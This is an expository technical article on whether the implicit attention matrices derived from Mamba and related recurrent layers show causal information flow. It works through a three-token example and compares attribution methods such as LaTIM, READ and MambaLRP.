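# Do the Implicit Attention Maps of Mamba and Other Recurrent Models Show Causal Information Flow?

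## How a Mamba layer is rewritten as an attention matrix

Mamba is a neural-network architecture for sequences such as text, audio or DNA. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) proposed it as an alternative to the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. A transformer compares every position in its input with every other position, so its computation grows with the square of the input's length. Mamba processes the input in order and keeps a summary of fixed size, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li et al., 2026) lists several recent large hybrid models that include recurrent layers such as Mamba-2, the second version of the design.

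A transformer computes tables of weights as it runs that link each output position to the input positions, and researchers have long displayed these tables as maps of what the model attended to. Mamba does not compute such a table, but Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) showed in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* that one can be derived with a few lines of algebra. Others have since used the derived table to explain what Mamba models do. Whether it shows which parts of the input caused an output depends on how it is derived.

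### Tokens, channels and attention

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vision model splits an image into small square patches and uses those as tokens. Either model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each place in that list is called a channel, so each channel contains a sequence of numbers, one per token.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for each token's vector and adds it to that vector. The running sum is called the residual stream. Much of the computation in a layer handles each token separately. Information moves between tokens only in certain operations, and in a transformer the main one is attention.

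Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, define attention broadly as a computation that assigns a score to every pair of positions. In the standard form, the layer computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. The product of token i's query with token j's key gives a score for the pair. A function named softmax then turns all the scores for token i into positive weights that sum to one, and the output at token i is a weighted sum of the values:

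y_i = α_{i,1} v_1 + α_{i,2} v_2 + … + α_{i,L} v_L

The weights α_{i,j} form a square matrix with one row per output token and one column per input token. In models that generate text, every entry with j greater than i is zero, because an output must not depend on later tokens.

### The selective scan

A Mamba layer moves information between tokens mainly through a recurrence, the selective scan. Each channel has its own state h, a short list of N numbers that starts at zero (N is 16 in the first-generation Mamba models). At token t the scan takes in one number x_t, updates the state and gives out one number y_t:

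h_t = Ā_t h_{t−1} + B̄_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

The decay Ā_t sets how much of the old state remains after step t. B̄_t sets how strongly the new input enters the state, and C_t maps the state to the output.

Earlier state-space models, such as one named S4, used the same two equations with constants in place of Ā_t, B̄_t and C_t. Training fixed the constants, and they stayed the same for every token of every text. Gu and Dao changed this. In Mamba, the layer computes a step size Δ_t and two projections, B_t and C_t, afresh at each token:

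B_t = S_B(x_t), C_t = S_C(x_t), Δ_t = softplus(S_Δ(x_t))

Here S_B, S_C and S_Δ are learned linear maps, and softplus(u) = ln(1 + e^u) keeps the step size positive. A is a learned constant with negative entries. The discrete coefficients are Ā_t = exp(Δ_t A) and B̄_t = Δ_t B_t, so each decay factor lies between 0 and 1. A large Δ_t erases nearly all of the old state and writes the current token in strongly, while a Δ_t near 0 leaves the state almost unchanged. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) stresses that the decay, write and read terms at a position all derive from the token representation at that position.

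The one-channel notation doesn't show how channels affect each other. The linear maps take all channels of the token's vector as input, and then each channel runs its own recurrence. Two channels of the same layer therefore exchange no state, but the coefficients of each depend on the values in the other.

The rule B̄_t = Δ_t B_t also differs from the one Gu and Dao published, which is the zero-order hold formula from control theory. Lahoti and colleagues point out that the released code for Mamba and Mamba-2 uses the simpler product, and they give a derivation for it that the earlier papers lacked. The choice of rule changes the values in the matrix and can change how they rank by size.

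### Unrolling the recurrence

The matrix appears on substituting each state into the next. With h_0 = 0,

h_1 = B̄_1 x_1

h_2 = Ā_2 B̄_1 x_1 + B̄_2 x_2

h_3 = Ā_3 Ā_2 B̄_1 x_1 + Ā_3 B̄_2 x_2 + B̄_3 x_3

and multiplying the last line by C_3 gives y_3 as a sum with one term per token. The same steps work for any length. The output at token i is the sum of α_{i,j} x_j over all j up to i, where

α_{i,j} = C_i (Ā_{j+1} Ā_{j+2} ⋯ Ā_i) B̄_j

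The entry is C_i B̄_i when j = i, because the product in brackets is empty, and zero when j > i. The equation for all tokens is y = αx, which has the same form as attention, and α is the implicit attention matrix of the scan.

The derivation is exact. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf split the scan's output by token, while Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, splits it by state coordinate, but both use the same recurrence. When he recomputed whole layers of first-generation Mamba models from their recorded inputs, the results matched the reference code to a relative error of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. His equations also include a term that the matrix formula omits. The code adds a learned multiple of x_t directly to the output, which is equivalent to adding a constant to the matrix's diagonal.

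In a model like S4 the same unrolling gives C Ā^{i−j} B̄, a number that depends only on the distance between the two tokens, so the matrix is the same for every text. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) prove in the peer-reviewed version of *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* that S4 and two of its relatives mix tokens in the same way for every input, while Mamba's mixing varies with the data. A Mamba layer therefore has a different matrix for each input, which Bhattacharya describes as "linear time-varying along each realized trajectory".

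The matrix also differs from a transformer's in that each entry can depend on more than two tokens. A transformer's attention score before softmax depends only on the query token and the key token. The Mamba entry combines C_i, which comes from output token i, and B̄_j, which comes from input token j, with a product of decays that has one factor from each token after j, up to and including i. Ali and colleagues use this difference to separate the two mechanisms formally. Their test problem is to output, at each position in a string of zeros and ones, the length of the current run of ones. One Mamba channel can solve it if the decay equals the input, because any zero then resets the count. They show that a single attention head working on single numbers cannot solve it, even for strings of length three.

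Mamba's implicit attention matrices don't go through a softmax, so their rows need not sum to one and their entries can be negative. Each channel has its own matrix, which is the sum of N matrices, one for each coordinate of the state. Ali and colleagues compare a small vision Mamba with 384 channels to a vision transformer with 3 attention heads. Published Mamba maps are therefore heavily processed. To draw theirs, they took absolute values and rescaled them, which discards each entry's sign and its size relative to entries in other maps.

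Later versions of Mamba can be rewritten the same way with small changes. In Mamba-2, a group of channels shares one decay per token, and Dao and Gu write the layer as an attention matrix without softmax, multiplied entry by entry by the accumulated decays. In Mamba-3, the state at step t also takes in x_{t−1} directly. The unrolling still works, but each token enters the state twice, at its own step and at the next, so the matrix entry for any earlier token gains a second term.

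### A three-token example

A single channel with a one-number state can be worked by hand. Let A = −1 and B = C = 1, and let the step size be Δ_t = softplus(x_t). The decay is Ā_t = exp(−Δ_t) = 1/(1 + e^{x_t}), and B̄_t = Δ_t. Only the step size is computed from the input here, whereas a real layer also computes B and C from the input. For x = (3, 0, 1), the scan runs as follows.

| Token | x_t | Δ_t = B̄_t | Ā_t | h_t = y_t |
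|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.049 | 0.047 | 9.146 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 4.573 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.313 | 0.269 | 2.543 |

The matrix is computed from the middle columns. For example, its entry for output 3 and input 1 is Ā_3 Ā_2 B̄_1 = 0.269 × 0.500 × 3.049 ≈ 0.410.

| | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 | 3.049 | 0 | 0 |
| y_2 | 1.524 | 0.693 | 0 |
| y_3 | 0.410 | 0.186 | 1.313 |

The third row reproduces the recurrence's last output, 0.410 × 3 + 0.186 × 0 + 1.313 × 1 ≈ 2.543. Its weights sum to about 1.9, whereas each row of a softmax matrix sums to 1. In the first column, the weight on token 1 falls from 3.049 to 1.524 to 0.410 as later tokens arrive. The values of tokens 2 and 3 determine the factors by which it shrinks, 0.500 and 0.269.

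By contrast, if Δ were fixed at 0.693 for every token, each decay would be one half and the third row would be (0.173, 0.347, 0.693) for any three input numbers.

The choice of rule for B̄ also changes the attention weights. Under zero-order hold, the same set-up becomes a standard gated recurrence, a special case that Gu and Dao derive. The third row of its matrix for x = (3, 0, 1) is about (0.128, 0.134, 0.731), and the output falls to about 1.115. Token 1 now has slightly less weight than token 2, whereas it had more than twice as much under the rule in the released code. Anyone who extracts such a matrix from a trained model has to use the same rule as the code that ran, because the formula in the paper can rank the tokens differently.

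### What the columns stand for

Column j corresponds to the scan's input at position j, not to token j itself. Before the scan, the layer passes the residual-stream vectors through a learned linear projection, a short convolution that mixes each token with a few of its predecessors, and SiLU, a smooth nonlinear function. Bhattacharya calls the result the "post-convolution, post-activation hidden signal". Short accounts of Mamba can obscure this difference by writing x_t for the token's representation.

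The 3 in the example stands for a number that already mixes a word with its neighbours, and above the first layer the vectors entering the projection also contain whatever earlier layers have added. The selection parameters come from this same processed signal. An entry of the scan's matrix connects two positions within one layer. It covers only the computation after the convolution and before the gate, which is a separate branch that multiplies the scan's output element by element. Relating input words to the model's final answer takes further steps, such as using a fuller matrix that includes the gate or multiplying matrices across layers.

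### Two meanings of "causal"

The literature on these models uses "causal" in two unrelated senses. In sequence modelling, a layer is causal if its output at position i uses no input from after i. Ali and colleagues use this sense when they call the Mamba layer a "variant of causal self-attention" and Mamba models "causal by definition", and it is why the matrix has zeros above its diagonal. Elsewhere in science, "causal" refers to cause and effect, or what would happen to one thing if someone intervened on another. Bhattacharya uses both senses in one paper. He warns that his method is not a "causal" compression scheme, meaning that it uses information from later in the text, and elsewhere asks what "causes" the pattern he observed.

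The two senses agree above the diagonal, where a zero does rule out an effect. The scan's coefficients at each step also depend only on the current and earlier positions, so changing a later token cannot alter an earlier output. On and below the diagonal, a nonzero entry does not guarantee an effect, and a zero does not rule one out. For many vision models, the matrix lacks even the zeros above the diagonal, because these models run one scan forwards and one backwards, and Ali and colleagues add the two matrices.

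### What the matrix is said to capture

After deriving the formula, Ali and colleagues interpret it in one sentence, writing that the element in row i and column j "captures how x_j influences y_i". They kept this wording in the peer-reviewed version, and they also use "influence" for the map they get by combining layers. The word can be read in at least three ways.

- *Contribution.* With every coefficient held at the value it took on this input, α_{i,j} x_j is the part of y_i that arrived from position j.
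- *Counterfactual dependence.* If x_j had been different, and the layer had recomputed all its coefficients accordingly, y_i would have differed by an amount that the entry indicates.
- *Effect of cutting one connection.* If someone set α_{i,j} to zero during the computation and left the other entries alone, the change in the model's output would show how much it relied on that link.

Researchers use more than one of these. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (Jiang, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about video, derives the same weight and calls it "the exact contribution" of an earlier token to a later output. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) turns off chosen entries.

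In a fixed model such as S4, replacing x_j with zero within a single channel of the state-space recurrence removes exactly α_{i,j} x_j from y_i. That is both the contribution of x_j and what cutting the link would remove, so the choice of reading would hardly matter. In Mamba, zeroing x_j does not simply remove this term, because x_j also helps set Δ_j, B_j and C_j. Changing x_j therefore changes α_{i,j} itself, as well as the weight of every earlier token whose path to the output runs through the decay Ā_j.

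## What an entry of the matrix measures when the input is held fixed

The contribution of token j to output i is the term α_{i,j} x_j in the unrolled sum. This definition freezes Ā, B̄ and C at the values the layer computed on one actual input, and treats only the numbers they multiply as inputs. With these coefficients frozen, the scan is a linear function. Doubling x_j doubles token j's term and leaves the others unchanged, and the terms add up to the output.

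For the last output of the three-token example, the terms are:

| Token | Input x_j | Weight α_{3,j} | Contribution α_{3,j} x_j |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.410 | 1.230 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.186 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.313 | 1.313 |

The weights alone give a misleading picture of this sum. Token 2 has almost half the weight of token 1 but contributes nothing because its input is zero. Token 3 has more than three times the weight of token 1, yet their contributions differ by only about 7%. A heat map of the matrix shows how much of a unit input at each position would reach the output, so it leaves out the size of the actual inputs.

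### Signs and cancellation

A reader can treat a row of transformer attention as a set of shares, but not a row of Mamba's matrix. Mamba's matrix has no softmax, and its entries can be negative because the layer computes B from the input with a linear map. If B had been −1 at token 1 in the example, the entry would have been −0.410 and the contribution −1.230. The output would then have been 0.083, about thirty times smaller, because two terms, each about fifteen times the size of the output, nearly cancel. A percentage share would mean little here. Ali and colleagues plotted absolute values, and such a plot would look the same for either sign of B.

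Terms can also cancel between channels. A token contributes separately to every channel, and Ali and colleagues average the matrices over all channels before they combine layers. Suppose a token has weight 0.5 in one channel and −0.5 in another. The average is zero, but the token may have raised one channel a lot and lowered the other by as much, and later computation receives both changes. Averaging also counts a channel in which the token's value is zero as much as one in which it is large. For their class-specific maps, they multiply the averaged weights by averaged gradients and set negative results to zero, which removes evidence against the class.

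### Other exact ways to split the output

The terms α_{i,j} x_j add up exactly to the output, but other sets of terms do too.

A layer that outputs x² can be written as x times x, with weight x and value x, or as 1 times x², with a constant weight of 1. At x = 3 the weight is 3 in the first version and 1 in the second, while the output is 9 in both. The selective scan has the same ambiguity, because the step size Δ_j multiplies x_j and is also computed from x_j. The usual matrix counts Δ_j B_j as part of the weight, and Ali and colleagues group these two factors into a "key" by analogy with transformers. One could equally count them as part of the value, since the state receives the whole product Δ_j B_j x_j. The third row of the example's matrix would then be (0.134, 0.269, 1) instead of (0.410, 0.186, 1.313), and token 2 would outrank token 1, but the contributions would still be 1.230,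 0 and 1.313. Moving a factor between weight and value can therefore reverse a ranking by weights, but leaves the contributions unchanged as long as the factor comes from the same token.

The decays are harder to assign because they come from other tokens. In the example, token 2 adds nothing to the state, but its decay of 0.5 halves what token 1 left there. The contribution formula counts this halving as part of token 1's weight. We could instead credit each token with the change in the state at its own step. The state goes from 0 to 9.146, then 4.573, then 2.543, so the three tokens get scores of 9.146, −4.573 and −2.030. These scores also add up to 2.543. Token 3, which made the largest contribution under the contribution formula, now has a negative score, and token 2's score changes from zero to −4.573.

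Both accounts are exact, so choosing between them takes a further requirement. One possible requirement is that each token's term should depend only on that token's own input and be zero when that input is zero. With frozen coefficients, only α_{i,j} x_j satisfies this, which can be checked by setting all the other inputs to zero. The account based on state changes fails because token 2's −4.573 is half of what token 1 wrote. This argument holds only while the coefficients stay frozen. In the running model, token 1's 1.230 also depends on token 2, through the decay.

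The choice of zero as the reference point is also a convention, because nothing in the layer marks an input of zero as the absence of a token. Measured from an input of 1 instead, the three tokens contribute 0.82, −0.19 and 0, plus a constant of 1.91. The token that contributed most when measured from zero now contributes nothing.

The contribution reading still holds despite these objections, but only under a convention that freezes every coefficient, measures inputs from zero and credits each term to the position whose value the state carried. This convention is reasonable because it follows the path that the numbers take through the recurrence. It also matches a common practice for transformers, in which researchers hold the softmax weights fixed and credit the token whose value vector the weight multiplies. Under this convention, token 1 supplied 1.230 of the output's 2.543, but token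 2 also affected that amount, because its decay halved token 1's term.

The same choice arises at the gate, where two input-dependent numbers multiply each other. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) passes an output score backward through the network by rules that preserve the score's total, and at the gate it gives half the credit to each factor. The two methods described next treat the gate as a constant and give all the credit to the scan.

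### LaTIM: from the sum to a score for each pair of tokens

Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, extend the sum from the scan to a whole Mamba layer. They wanted one number for each pair of tokens, because a 370-million-parameter Mamba model has 48 layers and 1,024 channels, which gives too many matrices to inspect. For each output token i and input token j, they compute the vector that token j adds to the layer's output at i.

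The calculation follows token j through the layer. The convolution spreads the token over several neighbouring scan positions, so the calculation multiplies the token's part at each position by the corresponding matrix entry and adds up the results. It then multiplies the sum by the gate at token i and applies the layer's output projection. Mamba-2 has an extra normalisation step after the gate, and the calculation treats that step's scaling factor as a constant.

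The convolution outputs a sum over neighbouring tokens, and the SiLU applied before the scan makes their contributions difficult to separate, because the SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. If two neighbours supply 2 and −1, the layer computes SiLU(1) = 0.731, whereas SiLU(2) + SiLU(−1) = 1.493. Pitorro and Treviso approximate the first expression with the second because this gave a smaller error than the alternatives they tried. For a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, the average gap between the approximated and true layer outputs rose from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third.

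They also removed the activation and continued training the model, which brought the error to zero. Translation quality barely changed, at 83.3 against 83.4 on an automatic quality score. But the exact decomposition describes the retrained model, not the original.

Freezing one more factor makes the split exact without retraining. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, write SiLU(u) as sigmoid(u) times u and count the sigmoid as part of the weight. In the example above, the two neighbours get 0.731 × 2 = 1.462 and 0.731 × (−1) = −0.731, which add up to 0.731. Pitorro and Treviso already freeze the selection parameters, the gate and the normalisation, so their approximation error comes from leaving the sigmoid unfrozen.

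To turn each contribution vector into a number, they try three scores that earlier researchers developed for transformers:

- **Length.** The score is the length of the vector, which ignores whether it adds to the output or cancels part of it.
- **ALTI.** The score measures how much smaller the layer's output would be without the vector, and it is zero if the output would be larger.
- **ALTI-Logit.** The score measures how far the vector pushes the model towards the predicted word, and it traces that credit back through earlier layers.

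The choice matters most when terms cancel. In the sign-flipped example, where the output is 0.083, the length scores are 1.230 and 1.313. ALTI gives both tokens zero because removing either one would make the output larger in magnitude.

Pitorro and Treviso tested the scores on small models that they trained to repeat a string of 50 tokens. A good map should link each copied token to its original. For Mamba-2, the length score matched this pattern with an average precision of 0.86, compared with 0.49 for the matrix of Ali and colleagues. For the first-generation Mamba, the length score reached 0.41 and the matrix 0.36, while ALTI did best with 0.47.

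Their test of what they call faithfulness compares the maps with a pattern that a copying model ought to show, which may not match what the trained model computes. They also counted three adjacent diagonals as correct because their own maps had shown links spread around the main one, so the reference depends partly on the kind of map being tested.

One test compared the maps with reference word alignments for German-to-English translation. With each method taken at its best layer, the length score had an error rate of 0.44 to 0.52 across four models, while the matrix of Ali and colleagues had an error rate of 0.84 to 0.85. Among methods that combine all layers into one map, MambaLRP beat ALTI-Logit in all six comparisons on first-generation models, so a good account of single layers did not lead to the best account of the whole network.

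In one retrieval example, the prompt contained two "magic numbers" with different labels, and the model returned the wrong one. The length score highlighted both numbers, while the matrix of Ali and colleagues emphasised words such as "determined" and "mentioned". This suggests that such maps can help find the candidate answers, but even the better map, the length score, does not explain why the model chose the wrong one.

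### READ: from the sum to a class score

The problem is smaller for a classifier, because its decision depends on one position. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) work with VideoMamba, which cuts each video frame into patches and adds a class token whose final vector goes to the classifier. Each block scans the sequence in both directions. The class token comes first in the forward scan and therefore last in the backward scan, where its state contains a term from every patch.

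READ needs only the last row of the backward scan's matrix. For a clip of 16 frames, which has 3,137 tokens, the full matrices for all channels and blocks of the small model would take 1.3 terabytes. With L as the last scan position, the contribution of position s in one channel is

α_{L,s} x_s = C_L · exp(A(Δ_{s+1} + … + Δ_L)) · Δ_s B_s · x_s

Here a single exponential of the summed step sizes replaces the product of decays. The formula gives the term for one state coordinate, and READ sums these terms over all coordinates. Trędowicz and colleagues then multiply by the gate and the output projection to get the vector that each position adds to the class token. They hold the gate constant, although when they transplanted parts of the computation between clips, they found that the gate largely determines the predicted class. Up to this point, the decomposition is exact within a block.

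The step from a block's output to the class score is an approximation. A block adds a vector to the class token's residual stream, which later blocks read and transform. READ counts only the vector's direct effect on the classifier and omits any effect through later blocks. Trędowicz and colleagues call the result a first-order estimate. READ also attributes to position s everything in the vector at that position, including what earlier blocks moved there from other patches.

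The direct route has its own complication, because the classifier normalises the residual stream before computing a score. With r as the stream, w as the classifier's weights for one class and D as the number of channels, the score apart from a constant is √D (w · r)/‖r‖. Multiplying r by any positive number leaves the score unchanged. Suppose a two-channel stream is (3, 4), the weights are (1, 0), and a block adds another (3, 4). The score stays the same, but projecting the block's vector onto the classifier's weights would credit the block with 3.

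The gradient of the score avoids this error because it drops the part of w that points along r. But a gradient describes small changes, and blocks often move the stream a long way, so READ averages the gradient along the straight line from the stream before the block to the stream after it. The blocks' credits then add up to the total change in the normalised score, with a median relative error of 7.5 × 10⁻⁷. This removes the error from the final normalisation, but not the error from ignoring the routes through later blocks.

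Trędowicz and colleagues then adjust the scores in ways that depart from the exact sum:

- They redistribute each position's credit over the neighbouring patches that the convolution mixed into it. They use only the size of the convolution's weights, because keeping the signs produced maps that did worse than random ones.
- In each block, they keep the 96 channels that matter most for the class and drop the rest. The small model has 768.
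- They shrink the score of any patch whose terms disagree. If two terms are +5 and −4, their sum is 1 and their sizes add up to 9, so READ multiplies the sum by (1/9)² and gets about 0.012. A patch with a single term of +1 keeps its full score.

After these steps, the scores no longer sum to any quantity in the model, so the final map is a processed version of the contributions. The processing helped on Kinetics-400, but on Something-Something v2 the map without it ranked frames better, with a faithfulness score of 0.174 against 0.154.

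### How decay favours some positions

Decay gives positions near the end of a scan more weight, regardless of their content. In the fixed-step version of the three-token example, the weights doubled with each step towards the output. Ali and colleagues found a similar effect in an image model, where patches near the class token had more influence on it when averaged over the test set. In VideoMamba's backward scan, the patches of the first frame enter last, so their contributions have decayed least when the class token reads the state.

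More recent tokens do not always get higher scores, because the step sizes depend on the input. When Pitorro and Treviso asked a model to find the most frequent words in a passage, one word occurred 68 times, and its first few occurrences had much higher average scores than the rest.

Trędowicz and colleagues tested for position bias by running the methods on 40 clips of random noise, which contain nothing to recognise. They measured the correlation between a frame's score and its place in the clip, so a negative correlation means earlier frames tended to score higher.

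| Model trained on | READ | MambaLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Something-Something v2 | +0.07 | −0.72 |
| Kinetics-400 | −0.29 | −0.51 |

A random map on Something-Something v2 had a correlation of +0.04, so READ showed no detectable bias there. On real Kinetics-400 clips with the small model, the first frame had the highest score in 67% of clips under MambaLRP and 28% under READ, compared with about 6% expected by chance. On the other two datasets, the first frame had the highest score under READ about as often as expected by chance.

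Trędowicz and colleagues attribute the difference to the signs of the terms. Decay enlarges positive and negative terms alike, so they tend to cancel when added, but a score that accumulates magnitudes keeps the slope. READ also divides each frame's score by the square root of a term that measures how much could reach the class token from that frame, regardless of the frame's content.

The noise test assumes that a video without content should produce a flat profile. But decay is a real property of the model, and a frame that enters the scan late may be able to change the class score more than an early one. READ's frame scores are therefore better evidence of which frames contained support for the class than of how sensitive the model is to each frame.

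### Faithfulness, cost and limits

Trędowicz and colleagues compared the methods with perturbation tests. They restored the parts of a clip in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the class rose, then removed them in the same order and measured how quickly it fell. The faithfulness score is the area under the first curve minus the area under the second, so higher is better. They ranked whole frames (time), patches within each frame (space) and all patches in the clip together (joint). The small VideoMamba model gave these results, with READ before MambaLRP in each cell:

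| Ranking | Something-Something v2 | Kinetics-400 | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.154 / 0.184 | 0.144 / 0.139 | 0.298 / 0.253 |
| Space | 0.364 / 0.451 | 0.433 / 0.536 | 0.467 / 0.564 |
| Joint | 0.390 / 0.474 | 0.452 / 0.547 | 0.547 / 0.610 |

READ ranks frames better on two of the three datasets, although its lead on Kinetics-400 is very small. MambaLRP ranks patches better on all three, plausibly because it traces credit back through every layer, including the routes that READ leaves out. At ranking frames, READ led on Kinetics-400 and COIN with the small and medium models but trailed on both with the tiny one, which the paper's conclusion does not mention. The COIN figures come from the 706 test videos that were still available online.

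READ needs one forward pass and no backward pass, but this saves little time. On the medium model, plain classification takes 37 milliseconds, READ adds 125, and MambaLRP adds 143. The MambaLRP figure comes from after Trędowicz and colleagues rewrote its slow scan code, which originally took about 20 seconds per map.

The saving in memory is much larger. MambaLRP must store the activations of all blocks for its backward pass, which takes 7.01 gigabytes beyond what the model itself uses. READ can process and discard one block at a time, which takes 0.06 gigabytes. This adds 172 milliseconds, compared with 125 for the faster version of READ, and produces identical maps.

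Trędowicz and colleagues state that READ does not decompose the final class score exactly, and that some bias towards early frames remains on Kinetics-400. They tested READ only on VideoMamba classifiers that read a class token, so their results do not show whether it works for other Mamba models or other ways of reading the output.

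## What happens to the output when a token is changed

A token's contribution is calculated with every coefficient held fixed. Counterfactual dependence measures how much the output changes when the token changes and the layer recomputes Δ, B and C for the new input. In the selective scan, the two quantities can differ in size and even in sign.

Here, changing token j means changing x_j, the scan's input at position j. Changing a word in the text has wider effects, because the convolution spreads the change to neighbouring positions and the gate also depends on the word.

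### Splitting the derivative

For very small changes, the derivative of y_i with respect to x_j measures counterfactual dependence. The output is the sum of α_{i,k} x_k over all k up to i, and x_j affects both the inputs and the weights in that sum. The product rule therefore gives

∂y_i/∂x_j = α_{i,j} + Σ_k (∂α_{i,k}/∂x_j) x_k

The first term is the matrix entry, which is the whole derivative if the coefficients are held fixed. The sum is the selection part, which includes changes in the weights of other tokens as well as token j's own.

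Only some of the weights contain x_j. A token after j has a weight built from its own B̄ and from later decays, so changing x_j leaves it alone. Token j's own weight contains B̄_j, and the weight of every token before j contains the decay Ā_j. The terms for those earlier tokens add up to the state just before token j, so for j < i the derivative becomes

∂y_i/∂x_j = C_i (Ā_{j+1} ⋯ Ā_i) [ B̄_j + (∂B̄_j/∂x_j) x_j + (∂Ā_j/∂x_j) h_{j−1} ]

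When j = i there is also a term (∂C_i/∂x_i) h_i, because the last token also determines how the layer reads the state. Only the first term in the square brackets appears in the implicit matrix. The second comes from the token's effect on how strongly it is written into the state, and the third from its effect on how much of the earlier state is kept. Ali and colleagues write that a matrix entry captures how x_j influences y_i, but this is true only of the first term.

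At the last output of the three-token example, where x = (3, 0, 1), the split is as follows.

| Token | Matrix entry | Selection part | Derivative of y_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.410 | +0.384 | 0.794 |
| 2 | 0.186 | −0.615 | −0.429 |
| 3 | 1.313 | −0.168 | 1.145 |

Token 1 has no earlier state to erase, so increasing x_1 only makes the layer write it more strongly, and the derivative is nearly twice the attention entry. For token 2, the entry is positive but the derivative is negative, because increasing x_2 also shrinks the 9.146 that token 1 left in the state, and this loss outweighs the gain from token 2 itself.

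In a real layer, the implicit matrices also omit effects between channels. The selection parameters depend on all channels, so changing the value in one channel changes the outputs of the others. In the small vision Mamba with 384 channels, the full derivative for one pair of tokens is a 384 × 384 table. The implicit matrices correspond to the 384 numbers on its diagonal, and the other 147,072 come entirely from selection.

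Distance affects both parts alike, since the product C_i (Ā_{j+1} ⋯ Ā_i) multiplies the whole bracket. *Sessa* (2026) proves a bound on the full derivative of a Mamba block that depends on the sum of the step sizes between the two positions. Unless the layer can hold Δ close to zero over a long stretch, a token's influence shrinks exponentially with distance. This limits how far the selection part can reach, but it does not make that part small relative to the entry.

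### Changing token 2 in the example

A derivative describes only tiny changes, so we test a larger one by raising x_2 from 0 to 1. If the coefficients stayed frozen, the output would rise by the attention map entry, 0.186, from 2.543 to 2.730. But the layer recomputes its coefficients, and the output falls to 2.328.

The step size at token 2 grows from 0.693 to 1.313, which has two effects on the output:

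- Token 2 now adds 0.353, where before it added nothing.
- Its decay falls from 0.500 to 0.269, which cuts token 1's term from 1.230 to 0.662.

The derivative correctly predicts a fall, but of 0.429, twice the actual fall of 0.215. The output keeps falling until x_2 is about 0.9, then rises to 2.750 at x_2 = 2, where the frozen map predicts 2.916. Neither the entry nor the derivative can describe this curve, so a claim about the effect of changing a token must include the token's new value.

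### Removing a token

Researchers often test a token's importance by removing it. In a sequence model, they can do this by setting the token's input to zero, replacing it with something else, or deleting the position, which shortens the sequence. The table shows how each choice changes the example's final output of 2.543.

| Token | Contribution | Set to 0 | Set to 1 | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
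| 1 | 1.230 | −1.230 | −1.053 | −1.230 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.215 | +1.230 |
| 3 | 1.313 | −0.257 | 0 | +2.030 |

Token 2 is already zero, so it contributes nothing and setting it to zero has no effect. Deleting it raises the output to 3.773, because the model halves the state when it reads the zero, and deletion removes that step.

Token 3 makes the largest contribution, yet setting it to zero lowers the output by only 0.257. This removes its term of 1.313, but its decay factor rises from 0.269 to 0.500, so token 1's term grows from 1.230 to 2.286. Deleting token 3 instead moves the reading to token 2, where the output is 4.573. The contribution matches the effect of removal only for token 1, because it has no earlier state to erase.

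Setting an input to zero is a poor approximation of removing the token here. An input of −5 at token 2 comes much closer because it makes the step size nearly zero, and the output is then 3.747. In trained models, the layer adds a learned constant before applying softplus, as the pseudocode of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues shows, so the decay at an input of zero depends on that constant.

### How softmax attention differs

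Transformer attention weights also depend on the input, so freezing them leaves something out too. Softmax couples the weights in a row, because it divides the exponential of each pair's score s_{i,j} by a total over the row:

α_{i,j} = exp(s_{i,j}) / Σ_k exp(s_{i,k})

If changing token j moves its weight from α to α′, every other weight in the row is multiplied by (1 − α′)/(1 − α), provided j is not the output token itself. A rise from 0.2 to 0.6, for example, halves all the others. A token whose value vector is zero contributes nothing to the sum, but deleting it still raises the other weights. So in transformers too, a token's contribution to the output can differ from how much the output would change if the token were changed or removed.

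In softmax attention, a token's weight shows how much it reduces the other tokens' weights. Deleting a token with weight α multiplies the remaining weights by 1/(1 − α), so a token with a tiny weight barely affects them. But in Mamba's matrix, a token with zero weight can still have a large effect on the others. If the layer computes B_j = 0 at token j, that token's whole column is zero and looks blank in a heat map, but a large step size at the same position can still erase the state left by earlier tokens.

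Changing one token in softmax attention scales all the other weights by the same factor, regardless of position, whereas changing token j in Mamba affects the weights of only the tokens before it. Raising x_2 to 1 in the example cuts token 1's weight from 0.410 to 0.221, while token 3's weight stays at 1.313. Ali and colleagues simplify the formula by replacing softplus with a function that is zero for negative inputs. In that version, only tokens with a positive step-size signal reduce the weights of earlier tokens.

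### MambaLRP: holding the selection parameters constant

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which compares explanations of image models with where people look, finds few studies that thoroughly examine explanation methods for Mamba. MambaLRP (NeurIPS 2024) was an early method designed for the architecture, and later work uses it as a baseline.

Like other relevance propagation methods, it requires conservation. The shares of the output score that enter a layer must have the same total as the shares that leave it, so that no layer artificially inflates or suppresses them.

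Rezaei Jafari and colleagues began with gradient × input, which multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it. In the three-token example, this gives 3 × 0.794 = 2.383 for token 1, 0 for token 2 and 1.145 for token 3. The total is 3.528, which exceeds the output of 2.543 by 0.985. This excess is the selection part of each derivative multiplied by its input, summed over the tokens.

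They find the same cause when they analyze a single step of the scan. They prove that the mismatch consists of the terms through which Ā, B̄ and C depend on the input, and that these terms are usually not zero. They therefore treat the three coefficients as constants in the backward pass and leave the forward computation unchanged. In the example, this gives the frozen-coefficient contributions 1.230, 0 and 1.313, which add up to the output. They call the resulting scan locally non-selective.

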